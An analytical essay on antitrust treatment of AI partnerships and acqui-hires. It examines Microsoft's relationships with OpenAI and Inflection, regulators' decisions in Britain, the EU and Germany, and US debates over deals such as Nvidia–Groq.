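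Microsoft also had a legitimate reason for some exclusivity. It had agreed to build a series of supercomputers for OpenAI, which exposed it to the hold-up problem that Auer and his ICLE colleagues had described. The hold-up risk can justify requiring OpenAI to buy the computers that Microsoft built for it, but is a weaker justification for stopping Amazon and Google from selling the finished models on their clouds.

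### Dependence without control

Some scholars think that focusing on control misses the main danger. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025) presents Josef Drexl and Daria Kim's view that alliances between large technology companies and smaller AI developers promise efficiency but put competition in innovation at risk. They want developers to remain free to choose their own licensing and research strategies, including whether to release models openly. A developer that depends on a partner may lose some of that freedom even if the partner never gives it instructions.

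Suppose, for example, that OpenAI could earn 30 from a joint product with one of Microsoft's software competitors, and that the product would cost Microsoft 50 in lost sales. Microsoft's 27% stake would bring it only about 8 of the 30, so it would want to stop the project. If OpenAI needs Microsoft's consent, or will need more computing power from it next year, OpenAI has good reason to drop the idea before Microsoft objects. Customers would lose a product, and a competition authority would find no refusal by Microsoft.

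The CMA decision contains some evidence of this kind of pressure. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the company apparently built its product through OpenAI's API instead, which suggests that rivals could sometimes get the technology by another route. Microsoft's hold over computing power also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. But when Apple proposed putting ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft eventually seemed content with the deal. The published decision redacts most of the detail, so it is hard to judge how often Microsoft prevailed.

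According to a post on Drexl and Kim's paper (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), secret contract terms hamper both the theory and the analysis of partnerships. The objection therefore identifies a plausible harm, but nobody outside the companies can measure its size. It also applies more strongly in the EU, whose control test would miss a dependent but self-governing startup, than in Britain and Germany, whose tests are broad enough to take dependence into account. The British and German authorities both recognised Microsoft's influence but could not act because of when Microsoft had acquired it.

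Dependence can also be mutual. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. A supplier with so much to lose has a strong interest in its customer's growth, as Auer's argument about cloud companies would predict. But Microsoft would not necessarily welcome growth that harmed its own software business.

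### Whether to widen the rules

ICLE answered the critics in a white paper, *AI Partnerships and Competition: Damned if You Buy, Damned if You Don’t*. The paper's page on the ICLE website lists no authors, so the argument is ICLE's and not necessarily Auer's. In the abstract, ICLE accepts that companies often structure partnerships to avoid merger-control thresholds, but argues that the deals usually help competition by giving startups capital, infrastructure and a route to customers. It describes fears about foreclosure and switching costs as theoretical and points to new entrants, falling prices and growing rivalry. It warns that extending merger rules to partnerships without control would undermine legal certainty and deter useful collaboration.

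The British inquiry supports the point about certainty. The CMA acknowledged that there was no "bright line" between material influence and control, and it took 15 months to decide which Microsoft had, while the companies kept changing the contracts. The case offers less support for the fear that scrutiny deters investment. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from outside investors and announced Stargate while the inquiry was open. But investors may treat smaller startups differently from a company as sought-after as OpenAI.

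Evidence about the whole market cannot settle the dispute about dependence either, because a developer can avoid products that would upset its backer even while prices fall and new models appear. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, by one of Auer's co-authors, argues that lasting market power and demonstrable harm "remain elusive" several years into the boom. That is a fair challenge to predictions of monopoly, but Drexl and Kim have a narrower concern. Jing makes the related argument, on the competition-policy site ProMarket, that investments and partnerships among the largest AI companies may weaken their incentives to compete even in a market that appears competitive.

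Other scholars view the partnerships more favourably. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, treats them as an efficient division of labour and says they are usually non-exclusive. Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI was an important exception. Teodora Groza, a competition scholar at Stanford, compares the partnerships with alliances in the biotechnology industry of the 1990s, where the sociologist Walter Powell found that companies with fewer alliances grew more slowly. Four of the eight most valuable biotechnology firms in 1994 were among the eleven with the most research collaborations. The comparison supports ICLE's case for partnerships, although promising firms may simply have attracted more partners.

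In *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, Groza thinks that the design of a partnership matters more than its existence. Groza agrees with the CMA that Microsoft lacked control of OpenAI, but sees a larger risk across the market, where a web of deals might leave some startups without computing power. In Groza's view, open, non-exclusive partnerships would cause little concern. Groza also argues that competition law has no meaningful tool for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels. This goes too far, since the German authority pointed out that the ordinary rules on cooperation applied to Microsoft and OpenAI as separate companies, and the Commission used the rules on dominance to ask about exclusivity.

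Proposals for reform differ mainly in which law they would change. Drexl and Kim suggest considering changes to the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets rules of conduct for the largest platforms, or a new legal instrument. Merger control also remains under discussion, and the law firm Mayer Brown reports that European competition authorities spent considerable time in 2025 on how to analyse partnerships under merger rules. Tech Policy Press describes the argument for applying those rules, which is that many small stakes and long computing contracts may together create market power although each falls below the threshold, and the objection that broader merger rules would also cover ordinary investments. The United States has meanwhile become more permissive towards technology mergers, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

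Microsoft's deal with OpenAI gives little support for simply lowering the threshold for merger review. Germany could not review the partnership, even though its test did not require control and it had a rule for expensive deals with small companies. A broader test would have helped only if the authority could also return to an old investment once the startup became important, which would leave investors uncertain for years, as ICLE fears. Rules on exclusivity avoid this problem because an authority can apply them whenever a contract begins to shut out competitors, regardless of when the investor bought its stake.

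## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and later deals like it

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. In May 2023 the company released Pi, a chatbot it promoted as a free companion with emotional intelligence. Investors, including Microsoft, put more than $1.5 billion into Inflection and valued it at over $4 billion. Microsoft had also given it a line of credit. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them, according to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review.

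The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the British decision on the deal, lists several contracts that accompanied the hiring. Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It paid separately for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the recruitment. It also increased the line of credit and agreed that some of the engineers would help their old company through a transition period.

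The CMA's published decision leaves out the prices. Auer and Zúñiga gave a figure of $620 million, while Reuters reported $650 million. Fridman explains that the $620 million was for the licence and that Microsoft paid another $30 million for the agreement not to sue.

Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling its models to businesses. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free users' messages and let users export their data.

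### Whether hiring a team can be a merger

Auer and Zúñiga wrote in May 2024 that hiring two of Inflection's three founders did "not currently fall under the scope of UK merger laws". They accepted that the licence might give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection's strategy, but saw no evidence of such control. They also counted the deal among those that showed none of the usual signs of a killer acquisition.

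The CMA rejected their view of the law in September. British merger law applies to "enterprises", which it defines as the activities of a business or part of them, so a buyer can acquire an enterprise without buying a company. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets". A firm that buys equipment and hires people on the open market gets only bare assets, but it gets an enterprise if it gains something extra because those assets had already been working together. The CMA's guidance already stated that employees alone could be enough, although the law firm Weil notes that the CMA had never applied this to an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to hire a startup's staff.

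Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. Microsoft needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property, and could do what it liked with them.

The CMA judged the deal by its result rather than its form. AI products soon become outdated unless skilled people keep developing them, so it regarded the development team as the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects and shared ways of working that could start immediately on Microsoft's own products and continue Inflection's consumer work there. The CMA considered the team and its know-how sufficient by themselves, and thought the licence strengthened the case. It also pointed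 out that Microsoft had obtained the waiver before making job offers to all of Inflection's employees. Microsoft paid for that waiver, which employers don't normally do when they hire a few engineers from another company.

The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's British turnover was too low, so the CMA used web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024 to estimate shares of supply. Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had no more than 5%, so together they were far below the required 25%. But the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which raised the combined share to between 60% and 70%. On this measure, the CMA could review the hiring only because of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft objected that Pi's users had stayed with Inflection, so its own share had not grown. The CMA replied that Pi's share just before the deal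 was the best available measure of the business that had moved to Microsoft.

Auer and Zúñiga's sentence is narrowly defensible, because the CMA never decided that hiring two founders would be a merger. But two months before they wrote, press reports had said that most of the staff had left, and on those facts their account of the law was wrong. They asked whether Microsoft could now control Inflection, but the more important question was how much of Inflection had moved to Microsoft.

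### Why the CMA cleared the deal

At this first stage, the CMA asks only whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. It found that the deal did not meet even this low threshold for opening an in-depth investigation.

Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was tenth of the 14 chatbots by British web visits and much smaller than the ninth. Its share was flat in early 2024, while many competitors grew. Inflection believed it led in emotional intelligence, but most competitors knew little about its abilities, and several said other chatbots had similar ones. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. Inflection had barely begun to offer its models to businesses, and the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing that made it stand out. The CMA could have found a loss of innovation without proving that Inflection's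 future products would have succeeded, but it concluded that competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing.

The CMA cleared the deal, as Auer and Zúñiga expected, but for a different reason. They had relied on their argument about suppliers, whereas the CMA treated Microsoft and Inflection as direct competitors and cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak one.

The deal also looks unlike the killer acquisitions that Cunningham and her colleagues found among drug companies. Few of the inventors in those deals joined the buyer, whereas Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection and had them work on Copilot. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, and it left Pi with Inflection. Pi's users may still have lost something when its developers left, but the evidence does not suggest that Microsoft hired them to remove a threat.

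Microsoft completed the deal before the CMA asked for comments, so the CMA's inquiry could not have delayed it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the formal investigation began on 16 July and ended on 4 September.

### The European referrals

Inflection's turnover was too small for an ordinary EU merger review. However, Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the European Commission to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition within their own borders. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the Inflection deal qualified and invited states to refer it. Seven did, including the Netherlands. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) explained that it feared Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer.

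On 3 September, the day before the British clearance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot refer a merger to the Commission if it has no power to review that merger under its own law. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision. Critics had called the Commission's use of its referral powers over-reach, while the Commission had defended them as a way to catch killer acquisitions, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

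The European Commission (2024) nevertheless said the deal was a "concentration", the EU term for a merger. In its view, Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and what remained of Inflection was moving into a different business.

Germany then considered whether it could review the deal itself. The Bundeskartellamt called it a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, enough to meet the German threshold for expensive deals with small companies. But Pi had too few users in Germany to count as substantial operations there, so the authority closed the case. Andreas Mundt, its president, described acqui-hires as a way to transfer a startup's "competitive potential" to the buyer and said his office could prohibit them if necessary.

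British, EU and German authorities all regarded the deal as a merger, but only the British authority, the CMA, assessed its effect on competition. The CMA looked at worldwide markets and cleared the deal, which gives some reason to think that an EU review would have cleared it too. The ACM has asked for a power to call in mergers that fall below the Dutch thresholds but look harmful. The Inflection case shows that mergers can escape review because they fall below such thresholds, but it is a poor example of the harm that might result.

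### The defence of acqui-hires

Two posts on the blog Truth on the Market discussed the subject in March and April 2026. ICLE's pages for them list no author, so they are evidence of the arguments ICLE publishes, not of Auer's own view.

Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* compares the worry about acqui-hires with the earlier worry about killer acquisitions, which made regulators suspicious of technology deals although most of the evidence came from drug companies. The March post accepts that an acqui-hire can harm competition, but disputes that companies design these deals to escape review, that the deals are inherently harmful, and that authorities need new powers to address them. It recommends analysing them under existing merger law.

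The British inquiry is a good example of that approach. The CMA used an old statute and existing guidance, looked at the evidence and cleared the deal in seven weeks. The EU and German results support the argument less, because both authorities considered the deal a merger but had no way under existing law to examine its effects.

Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Antitrust* goes further, arguing that hiring deals rarely break American law. It argues that the people hired can leave again, so the effect on market structure is too brief for section 7 of the Clayton Act, and that the harm would be too speculative for section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade. The April post argues that this gap is sensible because acqui-hires give founders a way out of a struggling company, protect their reputations and let workers change jobs, and because agencies could waste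 scarce resources on cases they would probably lose.

Hiring a team differs from other mergers because the buyer does not own the people it hires. Suleyman's team could leave Microsoft as it had left Inflection. But a departure years later would not necessarily restore the startup, since models age quickly, customers move on, and the old company may have changed its business by then. Whether the effect on competition is fleeting depends on how soon the team could compete again, which will vary from deal to deal.

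### Talent hoarding

A hiring deal could do harm even if the startup was never going to compete with the buyer. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model two rival firms and a startup in a separate market. Each firm knows how well the startup's team would suit it, but not how well the team would suit its rival. One firm can make an offer first, and if no deal follows, the other can make one.

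Suppose that the two firms earn 100 each and the startup earns 10. The first firm can acquire the team for 10, but the team suits it badly and would raise its profit only to 105. After paying, it would have 95, which is 5 less than it earns now. But there is an even chance that the team would suit the rival well, in which case the rival would acquire it and become much more efficient, and the first firm's profit would fall to 70. If the first firm waits, it can therefore expect an average of 85. It does better to buy the team and keep 95, even though the team costs more than it adds to the firm's profit.

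Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. In the example, the startup and the first firm together earned 110 before the deal and 105 afterwards. Customers may also lose the startup's product. The first firm could license a hoarded technology to the rival, and both could gain, but it cannot sell the rival its employees' labour in the same way.

The model does not support a general ban. If the chance of a good match with the rival were below one in six, the first firm in the example would do better to wait, and the only deals would be those in which the team suited the buyer. If good matches were very common, wasteful purchases would be rare. A ban is most likely to help consumers between these extremes, and an authority would struggle to know where a given market lies. Benkert and colleagues also cite studies finding that acqui-hired employees leave sooner than ordinary recruits. That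 fits the April post's point that talent moves on, but one would also expect early departures if some buyers had little use for the people they acquired.

Inflection fits the model imperfectly, because the model works best for young startups that one firm discovers before its rivals, and Inflection had famous founders and a $4 billion valuation. Microsoft also gave the team a central role, which makes it less likely that it hired them merely to keep them from other companies. Still, the CMA's clearance doesn't rule out talent hoarding, because the authority assessed only the loss of Inflection as a competitor, not whether the team would have done more for competition at another company.

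### American filing rules and the later deals

The Hart–Scott–Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the US authorities before completing large acquisitions of shares or assets. The threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to the law firm Torys (2026). Microsoft and Inflection did not file, although the payment far exceeded any such threshold.

Fridman argues that these deals are acquisitions of assets, namely the startup's know-how and business information. The authorities have mostly applied the filing rules to tangible assets, but Fridman finds support for a wider reading in their treatment of patent and technology licences, in orders requiring merging companies to sell parts of their business, and in guidance from foreign authorities. Fridman would distinguish these deals from ordinary recruitment by the price, the number of staff who move and whether the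 buyer takes over the startup's former work. The Inflection deal would meet all three criteria.

A duty to file does not make a deal unlawful, so Fridman could be right that the authorities should see large acqui-hires before they close, even if the April post is right that most acqui-hires are harmless. Filing would impose some delay and legal expense on harmless deals, the kind of burden that Auer's work stresses, but Fridman's criteria would limit it to a small number of expensive transactions.

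Fridman also disputes that these deals are a healthy exit for startups. In an ordinary sale, founders, investors and employees share the proceeds. In a license-and-hire deal, the company survives without its key people. The founders and the buyer choose who moves to the buyer, and those left behind may end up with worthless shares. Results for investors vary widely. Backers of Adept, whose founders went to Amazon in June 2024, only got their money back, while an early investor in the data company Scale AI expected $2.5 billion from its deal with Meta. If employees and investors come to expect bad outcomes, startups will find it harder to attract them.

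Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in February urging the FTC and the Justice Department to examine three newer deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law.

| Deal | What the buyer obtained | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | A 49% stake for more than $14 billion, and the chief executive | It cut 200 employees, and Google and other customers left |
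| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | A non-exclusive licence, two founders and research staff, for $2.4 billion | Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | A non-exclusive licence for $20 billion, and the founder, president and other staff | It remained a separate company |

The senators call all three deals de facto mergers, but the competitive risks differ. Windsurf made a coding assistant, and another developer took over what remained of the company after Google's deal. Scale AI prepared training data for Meta's competitors, who no longer wanted to depend on it once Meta half owned it. Those competitors lost an independent supplier, although their quick departure suggests that they had alternatives.

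Groq is the most serious case because it designed chips for running AI models, and Nvidia already dominated the chips used to train them. The deal is closer than Inflection's to the pattern in the drug study, where products overlapped and the buyer had few competitors. But Nvidia said that the new staff would help to develop the licensed technology, and Groq can still offer that technology to others because the licence is non-exclusive. An authority would need to find out whether Groq could still compete without the people who had led it.

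The senators also point to a rule that requires the authorities to disregard any device meant to avoid a filing and to look at the substance of the deal. This approach is more direct than Fridman's, but it works only if the authorities can show that the purpose was avoidance. Microsoft explained its structure differently, telling the CMA that buying all of Inflection would have brought it no material benefits.

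American officials had already begun examining such deals individually. The FTC opened an investigation into Inflection in 2024 and an informal inquiry into Adept, and the Justice Department later examined Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. In January 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine talent deals even without a merger filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would review acqui-hires. He also raised the possibility of new guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In March the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called attempts to avoid review through such deals a "red flag", Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters.

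The FTC would have difficulty challenging these deals in court. At a May 2026 panel summarised by Cornerstone Research, one speaker noted that the deals often transfer no shares or assets and seldom include an exclusive licence, which makes section 7 hard to apply. He added that challenging a mass hiring would be awkward for the FTC because it also wants workers to be free to change jobs. Fridman's theory addresses the first problem if courts accept know-how as an asset. The second is harder to avoid, since an order against the buyer could deprive employees of better-paid work without persuading them to return to the startup. In the summer, Torys was still advising companies to press for clear rules distinguishing useful movement of talent from anticompetitive consolidation.
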